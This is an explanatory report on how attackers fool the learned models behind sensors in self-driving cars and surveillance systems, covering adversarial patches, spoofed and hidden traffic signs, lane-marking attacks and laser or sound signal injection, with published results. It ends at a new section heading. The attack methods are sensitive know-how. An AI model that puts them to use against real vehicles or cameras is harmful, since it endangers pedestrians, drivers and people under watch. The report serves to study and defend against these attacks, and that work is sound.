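# Security of AIoT systems in driving and surveillance: how sensors feeding learned models can be attacked and defended

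## What an AIoT system is and how a sensor reading becomes an action

The artificial intelligence of things (AIoT) combines networked sensing devices with learned models that interpret what the devices measure. Examples include driverless taxis and camera networks that pick out people and raise alerts. In both, software turns a measurement into a decision within a fraction of a second, often without anyone looking at the measurement. Security therefore depends partly on whether the light, sound and radio waves reaching the sensors come from the scene they seem to come from, which passwords and encryption cannot verify.

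The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, defines AIoT as an "Internet of things powered by artificial intelligence" in *Challenges of and guidelines to standardization on artificial intelligence of things* (2023). The internet of things (IoT) connects physical devices to a network so that they can report readings or receive commands. For example, a networked thermometer sends a reading of 41 degrees to a server, and a person or a fixed rule interprets it. In an AIoT system, a model trained on data interprets the readings and outputs a description of the world, such as a pedestrian twelve metres ahead, walking left.

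The model can run in several places. ITU divides the work between the device, the "edge" (a nearby computer serving several devices) and the cloud. A surveillance camera might detect people itself, while an edge server in the building combines the output of several cameras and the cloud supplies updated models. A car has to handle urgent tasks such as braking on board because it can't wait for a network reply.

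The term AIoT is loosely defined. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence of Things* (2026), a draft standard for robots, ties it to models that run on the device itself. ITU's *Security threat analysis for artificial intelligence of things on devices* (2025) gives autonomous driving as an example of "agentic AI" instead, although the 2023 paper counts smart transportation as AIoT. For security, the label matters less than what the system is exposed to. According to ITU, plain IoT has to guard against data tampering, while AIoT also has to handle wrong inferences caused by the physical environment. In its power grid example, a strong magnetic field distorts a current sensor's reading, the model estimates the load incorrectly, and the system cuts the power, even though nobody has altered the data in transit.

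### The sensors

A visible-light camera records colour and texture, so it is the main sensor for detecting road signs, lane markings and faces, but it works poorly in the dark. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off, so it works at night. LiDAR times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. It works in rain and fog but captures less detail. An ultrasonic sensor times the echo of a sound pulse to measure short distances, mostly for parking.

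Two more sensors measure the vehicle's own position and motion. A GNSS receiver calculates position from the timing of signals from satellite systems such as GPS. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures motion with accelerometers and gyroscopes, and the vehicle uses its readings to keep estimating position when satellite signals drop out. Some vehicles also have microphones. Waymo (2026) fits several to the outside of its robotaxis to detect sirens and work out where they come from, often before the emergency vehicle is in view.

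Manufacturers combine these sensors very differently. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla; 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars for Waymo's current system; and 12 cameras, 8 LiDAR units, 6 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors for Baidu's RT6 robotaxi. Zoox also uses thermal cameras. Each sensor adds to the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can supply input to a system or take data from it. An attack that is serious for one of these vehicles may be impossible on another that lacks the targeted sensor.

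### From reflected light to the brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a "systematisation of knowledge" covering 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, points out that each module in the usual driving pipeline relies on the assumption that the one before it is correct. Perception, which here covers detection and tracking, turns raw sensor data into objects, positions and identities. The table follows one sensor reading of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

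| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the next stage takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser and radio reflections from the pedestrian | Pixels, a point cloud, distances and speeds | The readings come from the real scene |
| Detection | Those readings | A box around the pedestrian, a label and a confidence score | The list of boxes has no gaps and no extras |
| Tracking | Boxes from successive frames | One continuing object with a position and a velocity | The boxes all belong to the same person |
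| Prediction | Tracks of everyone nearby | The pedestrian's likely path over the next few seconds | The measured motion was real |
| Planning | Predicted paths, a map and the car's own position | A trajectory, as a series of timed waypoints | The trajectory is safe in the actual street |
| Control | The trajectory | Throttle, steering and brake commands | Nothing further: the car moves |

A detector typically discards every box whose confidence score falls below a cut-off, so an attacker can hide the pedestrian by pushing the score under the cut-off, without erasing the pedestrian from the image. The later stages then receive a list with no sign that anything is missing. The car's own position is a separate input, estimated from GNSS, IMU and often map data, and an error there can misplace the whole plan even if detection is perfect.

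Real systems do not fit the table neatly. The account of industry practice in *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is now out of date. It said that industry relied on separate modules and that designs in which one network goes from sensor data to driving decisions existed only for demonstration. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system trained as a whole. One encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model handles rare situations, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens much of this to the way Tesla and Wayve describe their own systems.

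Some systems still have separate stages, though. Waymo keeps an explicit list of objects between the learned parts, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. This check is useful because the car doesn't automatically trust every trajectory it is given. How much it helps against an attack seems to depend on where the checking layer gets its information. If the layer uses the same object list, it will miss any pedestrian the list omits.

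### From camera to alert

In a surveillance system, a visible-light camera and a thermal camera might both film a person walking through a car park at night. The cameras turn light and heat into two streams of frames. A person detector returns boxes with scores for each frame, much as in the car. The tracker links the boxes into one trajectory and gives it a number. The number is meant to indicate only that this is the same person as a moment ago, and it is right only if the detector supplied the right boxes.

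Identity matching tries to link the trajectory to a name or to a trajectory from another camera. The usual method converts a cropped image of the face or body into a list of numbers and measures its distance from stored lists. The nearest stored list counts as a match if the distance is below a threshold. This assumes that all the crops in a trajectory show the same person. If two people crossed paths and the tracker swapped them, the matcher can recognise a face correctly and still attach the name to the wrong trajectory. An alert rule then uses the identity, place and time to determine whether to notify a guard, make a recording or unlock a door. The guard mostly works from these notifications.

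Not every installation has all these steps. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) notes that a detector may trigger an alert directly, while a tracker may gather identity evidence over dozens of frames. A missed detection can therefore suppress an alarm in the first kind of system, but in the second the tracker may keep following the target through the missed frames. Surveillance failures are also harder to study than driving failures, because an alert that never fired leaves nothing to investigate, whereas a car hitting someone prompts an investigation.

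### What attackers want, know and need

A physical-world attack reaches the model through what a sensor measures, so the attacker doesn't need access to the software. Such attacks generally have one of four aims. Spoofing makes a sensor report something plausible but false, such as an obstacle on an empty road. A removal attack keeps the system from detecting a real object. Jamming overwhelms a sensor so that its readings are useless. The fourth aim is to make the system misidentify an object or person, so that it reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, for example, or records one person's trajectory under another person's name.

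Shen and colleagues divide attackers' goals into creating safety hazards, causing violations of traffic rules, reducing mobility and invading privacy. An attack on mobility uses a phantom obstacle or a permanent red light to leave the car stuck, which blocks the road behind it. An attack on privacy might reveal where a passenger has been. In surveillance, Dela Cruz and colleagues include floods of ghost detections that distract the operators.

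Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its learned parameters, and can compute which change to the input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker sees only the system's behaviour. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while most LiDAR and radar attacks assumed white-box knowledge. White-box results are useful as a worst case, but they reveal little about what a roadside attacker could do to a commercial car whose models are secret.

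Gupta and Passerone rate cameras as the easiest sensors to attack, since an attacker needs only a line of sight and perhaps a printed pattern. They rate LiDAR as medium difficulty and radar as medium to high, and both can be attacked from a distance. Ultrasonic sensors take little skill to attack, but the attacker must be close. Khan and colleagues assume a range of 10 to 100 metres for a combined attack on camera and LiDAR, which they simulated without building the emitting hardware. The attacker would also have to keep the two false signals aligned with each other while the car moves.

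How long an attack must last depends on the carrier and the target. A printed adversarial patch (a pattern optimised to mislead a model) stays in place after the attacker has left, while a laser or radio attack works only as long as someone aims it. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, and Shen and colleagues observe that missing a distant object may not matter for emergency braking. The attack has to work throughout the stretch of road where the car would otherwise react.

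### How to tell whether an attack worked

The simplest measure of an attack is its success rate per frame, which is the share of images or scans in which the model gives the wrong answer. This is easy to compute on recorded data, but it can mislead badly because tracking is designed to smooth over errors in single frames.

Suppose a removal attack hides a pedestrian from the detector in a fraction *p* of frames, independently from one frame to the next, and the tracker keeps reporting an object through *k* missed frames and recovers it at the next detection. The pedestrian is then absent from the tracker's output only when the detector missed them in all of the last *k* + 1 frames, which has probability *p* raised to the power *k* + 1. With *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 5, the attack hides the pedestrian from the later stages only about 12% of the time. With *p* = 0.95 and the same *k*, it does so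 about 74% of the time.

The weak point here is the assumption that frames are independent. A patch that works only at close range fails in most distant frames but succeeds in consecutive frames near the car, where it does harm, and an average over all frames hides this. The per-frame rate can therefore overstate or understate the danger. Dela Cruz and colleagues similarly argue that a surveillance attack that looks modest frame by frame may be more serious in operation if it causes a lasting mix-up of identities. Better measures for surveillance include the number of identity switches and whether an error persists over time and across both visible and thermal cameras.

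For cars, the alternative is an end-to-end test, which measures the behavior of the whole system, not just one model's output. The usual measures are collisions, lane departures, and whether the car completes its route. *AD$^2$* (2026) distinguishes between open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test replays recorded sensor data and compares the software's output with what an expert driver did. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the car, which changes what the sensors receive next, so the system can recover or make things worse.

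*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still fail to affect the full driving system. Shen and colleagues simulated attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that results for the detector and for the vehicle often contradicted each other. The systems tested predate 2025 and are now outdated, but measuring how an attack affects the whole vehicle is still a problem.

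*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial patches against three complete driving programs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The attacker had white-box knowledge of the vision model but no knowledge of the surrounding code. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs, so the car failed to complete its route.

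Patches designed to steer the car off course failed. In the two programs that the team analysed in detail, TCP and NEAT, the patch changed the direction that the model predicted but hardly changed the steering command. These patches would therefore have appeared successful in a test of the vision model alone. Both programs have a rule that compares the predicted path with the next GPS target and steers towards the target if they differ too much. When the team switched this rule off, the car left its lane under TCP but held its course under NEAT, probably because of NEAT's controller, the component that converts a planned path into steering and throttle.

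This experiment supports only cautious conclusions. The three programs date from 2021 and 2022 and use a camera without LiDAR or radar, and as far as the team knows, no deployed vehicle runs them. The team also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the attack easier. Still, it seems plausible that the asymmetry carries over to other designs, since a rule that compares the path with a GPS target would not flag a car for braking on the right path.

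Real-world tests are still less common than they should be. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only 15 included any, and even fewer varied the weather or the light.

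## Why a learned model behind a sensor gives attackers more to work with

Even a device with no learned model can act on a false reading, because its sensor accepts physical input from anyone within range. A lamp that turns on in the dark, for example, will also turn on when someone covers its light sensor. A learned model adds a second weakness, since it can turn a small, carefully chosen change in the input into a large error. An attacker can combine the two weaknesses.

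### What a sensor lets in

A camera records a poster of a pedestrian the same way it records a real pedestrian. The poster is an in-band input because it sends the camera the kind of light the camera is designed to measure. An out-of-band input falls outside the sensor's design range, or is a different kind of physical signal, but still changes the reading.

*SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides out-of-band inputs into two types. An out-of-range input is the right kind of signal but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound reaching a microphone. A cross-field input is a different kind of signal, such as a laser beam that makes a microphone record speech nobody spoke.

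Their framework is a seven-by-seven matrix with the same seven kinds of signal (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) along both sides. Each cell represents the conversion of one kind of signal into another. A sensor is vulnerable if some chain of conversions turns the attacker's signal into an electrical one and then into a digital reading. In the laser attack on microphones, the light produces heat, the heat causes movement, and the microphone converts the movement into a voltage, as it does with sound.

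Several physical effects make these chains possible. One is saturation. Above some maximum input *x*ₘₐₓ, a sensor's output stops rising and stays at a constant *c*:

*f*(*x*) = *c* for *x* ≥ *x*ₘₐₓ

The parts of a camera image that a strong laser saturates have the same maximum brightness whatever the scene looks like. Saturation can also make a vibration look like a constant offset, because the average shifts if only the upper half of the oscillating signal is cut off.

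Another effect is aliasing, which happens because digital sensors take readings at a fixed rate, *ω*ₛ. A signal with a frequency *ω* above half that rate appears in the data at a false, lower frequency:

*ω*ₐ = |*ω* − *kω*ₛ|, where *k* is *ω*/*ω*ₛ rounded to the nearest whole number

For example, a sensor that takes 100 readings a second would record a vibration of 101 cycles a second as one cycle a second, because each reading catches the vibration slightly later in its cycle. Wheels sometimes seem to turn slowly on film for the same reason. Sensors usually filter out high frequencies before taking readings, but some of a strong signal still gets through.

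Cross-field inputs often rely on resonance or wiring. Accelerometers and gyroscopes contain tiny moving parts that vibrate strongly at certain frequencies, so sound at one of those frequencies can register as motion. Wires inside a sensor can act as antennas and pick up radio waves.

Manufacturers mostly test sensors for accuracy with in-band signals, so datasheets rarely mention these effects. Shielding and better filters help, but designers can't remove every unwanted response. Some of these responses aren't practical threats. Xiao and colleagues found no attack that used heat as the injected signal, since heat is hard to send over a distance or to change quickly.

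The framework leaves out in-band inputs, such as false LiDAR returns, which use the kind of laser light the sensor expects, and printed patterns, which reflect ordinary light. A printed pattern can still cause an error because of how the model interprets the image.

### How a small change becomes a large error

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has optimised to make a learned model give a wrong answer. For an image *x* and a wrong answer *c*, the attacker looks for a changed image *x′* that solves this problem:

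maximise log P(*c* | *x′*) subject to ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

P(*c* | *x′*) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong answer, and *ε* limits the size of the change, often by capping the change to any single pixel. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) contrasts this targeted attack with an untargeted one, in which any wrong answer will do. A white-box attacker can calculate how the model's output responds to each pixel, change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises P(*c* | *x′*), and repeat.

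Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple model is vulnerable. Suppose a pedestrian detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above a threshold. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01. The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. All 10,000 changes push the score down, so it falls by:

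10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

If the pedestrian's score was 1.5 above the detection threshold, the detector now misses them, even though each pixel has changed by only about 5 levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its effects mostly cancel out. If an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight has a size of 0.01, and each pixel goes up or down by 0.02 at random, the score typically shifts by 0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the shift from the chosen change. A model can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still be easy to attack.

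Real neural networks are not linear, and researchers still disagree about why they are vulnerable. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that this is at least one cause, but acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) combines the linearity and superposition explanations, arguing that linearity makes attacks possible to compute and the arrangement of the features determines which changes do the most damage.

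*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. It examines the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For small colour images with 3,072 values each, this set extended in about 3,060 dimensions for a standard network, while real photographs of one class extended in roughly 10 to 20. Most images in the network's set look like noise to a person. Because the set nearly fills the space of possible images, a photograph of a dog is always close to an image that the network would classify as a cat.

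This standard network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Of the networks whose images the team displayed, the most robust classified about 71% correctly under attack, though a stronger attack might lower this. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The networks predate 2025, but the team still described the problem as unsolved in March 2026.

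### From altered pixels to real objects

The attacks described so far edit an image after the camera has captured it. *AD²* calls these digital attacks. It distinguishes them from physical attacks, which change an object in the scene, and physics-based attacks, which exploit the sensor's hardware. A physical attack is harder than a digital one because the attacker doesn't control how the camera sees the object. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues noted in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working after small changes in angle or lighting.

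Their solution, expectation over transformation, optimises the object for many viewing conditions at once:

maximise the average, over *t* drawn from *T*, of log P(*c* | *t*(*x′*)) − *λd*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*))

Here *x′* is the object's altered surface, and *t* is one combination of viewpoint, distance and lighting under which the camera might see it. *T* is the range of conditions the attacker wants to cover. The function *d* measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and *λ* sets how much weight that difference gets. At each step, the attacker's software picks some conditions at random, simulates the camera's view under each, and adjusts the surface to improve the average result.

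The team used this method to 3D-print a turtle that an image classifier would mistake for a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, something else incorrect in 16, and a turtle in only 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso succeeded in 59. That classifier is long out of date, but the approach is still in use. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also varied size, angle and lighting while optimising their patches.

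An attack that works under more conditions generally requires a more visible change. An adversarial patch makes a large, visible change to a small area. In the linear example, changing only 400 of the 10,000 pixels by 0.5 each would also shift the score by 2, if the weights in that area are of average size. People would easily see the patch, but they might take it for a sticker or an advertisement.

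### Optimising a signal against the model

An attacker can also optimise a signal aimed at the sensor. The attacker first measures how the signal changes the sensor's output and builds a simulation of that effect, then searches for the signal that causes the largest error in the model, within what the equipment can produce. Xiao and colleagues describe searches that use the model's gradients, as with ordinary adversarial examples. Without gradients, attackers can try a grid of signals or use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results so far. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes optimising infrared light, which people can't see, to make a model misread traffic signs.

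In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to tracking people in video. Sound can disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, while electromagnetic interference can add coloured stripes. The team simulated both effects within the range that earlier researchers had produced on real cameras. They then optimised the blur and stripes to change the tracker's internal description of each person as much as possible from one frame to the next, which made the tracker more likely to lose the person.

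On videos of dense crowds, the optimised blur lowered the score of a tracker called MOTR from 55.1 to 36.2 on a 100-point scale that combines detection and tracking quality. MOTR predates 2025, and the team did not direct any signals at a real camera. The main results compare the optimised blur only with clean video. Ordinary blur would probably have lowered the score too, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the optimisation.

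Attackers can combine signals with patches. Xiao and colleagues cite research on patches that take effect only when a sensor attack distorts the image in a particular way.

### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

An attacker who copies the model from a device has white-box access. Other attackers usually rely on transfer or on queries.

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises an adversarial example on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. The linear example shows why it might. Suppose a second detector has weights of the same size, and 90% of them have the same sign as in the first. The original change then pushes 9,000 pixels in the harmful direction and 1,000 in the other. This shifts the score by 1.6, enough to overcome the margin of 1.5. With 80% agreement, the shift is only 1.2 and the attack fails.

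Zhu and colleagues tried to improve transfer by optimising one patch on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on a third, SSD. The table shows each detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, on a large set of everyday photographs with the patches added digitally. Lower scores mean a more successful attack.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
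| Random noise | 60.1% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Earlier method, optimised on YOLOv5 alone | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

Both optimised patches also worked on SSD, although they worked better on YOLOv5, which the attackers had used to design them. All three detectors are older designs, so the results don't show how well the patches would work on a current commercial system.

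Some evidence suggests that attacks can transfer between complete driving models. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that a patch optimised on one version of TCP, one of the driving programs Wong and colleagues tested, also worked on a version with a different architecture. It worked about as well as when the attacker knew the target's weights. Both versions process images with the same type of network, which probably helped. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) notes that transfer in three-dimensional perception depends on the model family and how the model represents the scene.

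In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly submits inputs to the target system and uses the outputs to choose the next input. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can see whether each change helped. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start with an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original until the label is about to become correct again. Testing small random changes around that point shows which directions keep the label wrong, and the attacker uses those directions to get closer to the original.

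This usually takes thousands of queries, according to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026), and even that paper's more efficient method used 5,000 for its headline results. At one minute per query, driving a car past a sign 5,000 times would take more than 83 hours. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) adds that repeated queries are expensive and likely to raise an alarm.

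Querying a model is more practical when the attacker can use an online service or buy the same product and test it in private. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on face recognition that cut the number of queries from thousands to dozens by optimising a patch's position and pattern together. Defenders therefore can't rely on attacks needing many queries.

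### Where learning makes attacks harder

A learned model can also make a system more robust. A fixed rule may respond to any reading that crosses its threshold, whereas a neural network can often recognise an object despite noise. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, patches of random noise did no more harm than plain grey patches covering the same area. The three detectors had an average score of 56.3% with noise and 54.2% with grey. Xiao and colleagues note that when attackers use ultrasound to inject recorded voice commands into a microphone, AI software that checks the speaker's identity often rejects the commands.

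Learning thus helps against an attacker who can only create noise, but gives more options to one who can control the input precisely. Physical signals often don't allow that much control. Bouzidi and colleagues also tested a tracker called MeMOTR, which scored 69.6 on clean videos of dense crowds. A digital attack that could alter each pixel separately reduced the score to 37.7. Simulated physical effects reduced it only to 62.3 for blur and 61.4 for stripes, even though they lasted three frames at a time instead of one. Blur has only a few adjustable properties, so an attacker can't use it to control thousands of pixels individually.

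Distance, angle and lighting further distort a printed pattern, and a camera may not capture its faint details. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers who interfere with the camera itself must make the effect strong enough to mislead the model without visibly ruining the picture. In the studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, many radio-wave attacks worked only within 10 centimetres, while sound attacks on motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors reached at most 7.7 metres.

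Digital tests may exaggerate the danger of attacks. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) examined systems that use Wi-Fi signals to sense people and their movements. Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker's changes to the signal had to resemble what radio waves can do. Even these more realistic attacks were only approximated digitally, with nothing transmitted over the air.

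Closed-loop control, in which a system keeps correcting its actions based on new sensor readings, can compensate for some of the remaining errors. Xiao and colleagues cite drone flight controllers that resisted most of the rapid oscillations that sound caused in their gyroscopes. This is probably because corrections in opposite directions cancel out before the drone moves far.

Slow or constant errors are more dangerous than rapid ones because the controller keeps correcting for motion that isn't happening. A gyroscope measures how fast a vehicle is turning, so a false reading of one degree per second adds up to a 60-degree heading error after a minute unless another sensor corrects it. Aliasing makes this worse because it can make a rapid vibration look like a slow turn.

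Fooling a model also doesn't guarantee the outcome the attacker wants. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified mathematical model of a self-driving car, without testing a real one. If the car tends to slow down for obstacles, a phantom obstacle may be enough to stop it. If it tends to overtake them, it will drive around the phantom, and the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes to stop it.

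## Patterns and text placed where a camera will see them

Stickers on signs, patches on the road and printed words are in-band inputs. The camera records them accurately, and the error arises when software interprets the image. Researchers have used them to attack sign recognition, lane keeping and distance estimation, and more recently models that can read text.

### Traffic signs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes the best-known experiment, in which black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier take it for a different sign. This worked in 100% of the images taken in a lab and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported that such signs did not fool standard object detectors. A classifier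 only has to label a picture of a sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, so an attack that fools one may not fool the other. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed limit signs.

None of this showed whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported the first large test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS 2025 security conference. They tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four or which results belong to which car. They estimate that the five brands accounted for at least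 a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023.

One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, making five combinations of car and sign. The team tested each combination with three published removal attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), optimising each attack separately on two publicly available detectors. They drove past the sign three times for each of the resulting 30 combinations. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign.

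The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which both involved stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to an unfamiliar model. The published rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. RP2 and SIB, with reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, each worked in one combination, while FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, never worked.

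### When a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and hid the sign for up to a minute. They then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary tracking drops an object within about three seconds of the detector losing it. The team calls the longer retention spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores the sign with its location and discards it only after driving past.

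This makes removal attacks much harder and spoofing much easier. Suppose the car's approach to a sign has *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise what it detects, and an attack works in each stretch with probability *x*, independently of the others. A removal attack has to work in all of them, while a spoofed sign has to work only once:

removal: *xᵐ*

spoofing: 1 − (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the removal attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the spoofing attack about 97%, although a test that averages over frames would give both a success rate of 50%.

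Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to reassess the three removal attacks. They printed the attacks, measured how often each one hid a stop sign from the detector it was designed for, and estimated the effect on a car that uses spatial memorization and is driving at 25 to 35 mph.

| Removal attack, white-box | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
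|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres, where the car's camera would have a clear view of it.

Spatial memorization probably doesn't fully explain the failures on real cars, though. All six attacks tried on the one car without it failed, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it, so many of the attacks must have transferred badly. The test conditions also favoured the cars, because the team drove at 5 mph for safety. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed but less than four at 30 mph, which gives it fewer chances to detect the sign. Removal attacks might therefore do better at normal speeds, and three runs on sunny afternoons are too little evidence to settle the question.

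Later work gives some support to the prediction about spoofing. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. They drove two commercial cars past these pictures ten times per scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

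The attack exploits a difference between how people and detectors recognise signs. Without the word "STOP" in the generated images, only 19% of human responses still identified a stop sign, but the detector did so in 82% of images. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% thought the attack images showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. The disguise was far from perfect, since only 41% thought the attack images were likely to appear in daily life.

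A detector recognised the false stop sign in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day and 47.8% at night. Even the night-time rate is easily enough for a car that remembers signs. In a driving simulator, the car stopped for the false sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for older spoofing attacks, because their patterns became recognisable only at close range, too late to affect its decision. The tests on real cars measured only what appeared on the display, so they don't show whether those cars would have braked.

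### Lane markings

Automated lane centring steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. A model finds the lane lines in the camera image, the software plots a path between them, and a controller calculates the steering. If a pattern on the road makes the detected lines bend, the planned path bends too.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated such an attack against OpenPilot, open-source driver assistance software that people can install on ordinary cars. The software limits how quickly the steering angle can change, so misleading it for one camera frame would move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The pattern therefore has to keep working from frame to frame, and what the camera sees in each frame depends on how the car responded to the previous ones. For example, once the car steers left, the camera sees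 more of the road on the left.

The team therefore included a model of the car's motion in the optimisation. At each step, they calculated where the car would have moved and redrew the road from that position. They then adjusted the pattern to bend the detected lane lines further, while keeping it looking like dirt on a road repair.

In 80 recorded driving scenes with the patch added digitally, the attack took the car out of its lane in 97.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how faint the pattern was. This took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds the team assumed a driver needs to react. Modelling the car's motion greatly increased the success rate. With a 12-metre patch, the method succeeded in 66% of scenes. A patch optimised for a range of views of a single frame, using expectation over transformation, never succeeded, and drawing a false lane line worked in 2.5% of scenes.

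The physical evidence is less direct, because Sato and colleagues tested a printed patch only on a paper road at one-twelfth scale. In that test, OpenPilot output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4 degrees, and the effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions. In a full driving simulation, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time, but the patch was 70 metres long.

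In the test with a real Toyota Camry, the team fed false lane lines directly into the software instead of using the patch. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same false lane lines. The forward collision warning came on in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never activated. This is good evidence that the car's other safety features would not have caught the error, but it doesn't show how often a full-size patch would cause the error on a real road.

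The software that Sato and colleagues tested is now out of date, but *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found OpenPilot still highly susceptible to patches, which affected its speed control as well as its steering. Attacks that pushed the car sideways were hard to counter, although very alert drivers prevented more of them. A comparison with a planned route kept one of the driving programs tested by Wong and colleagues in its lane, but a basic lane-centring system may lack this check.

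### Distance from two cameras

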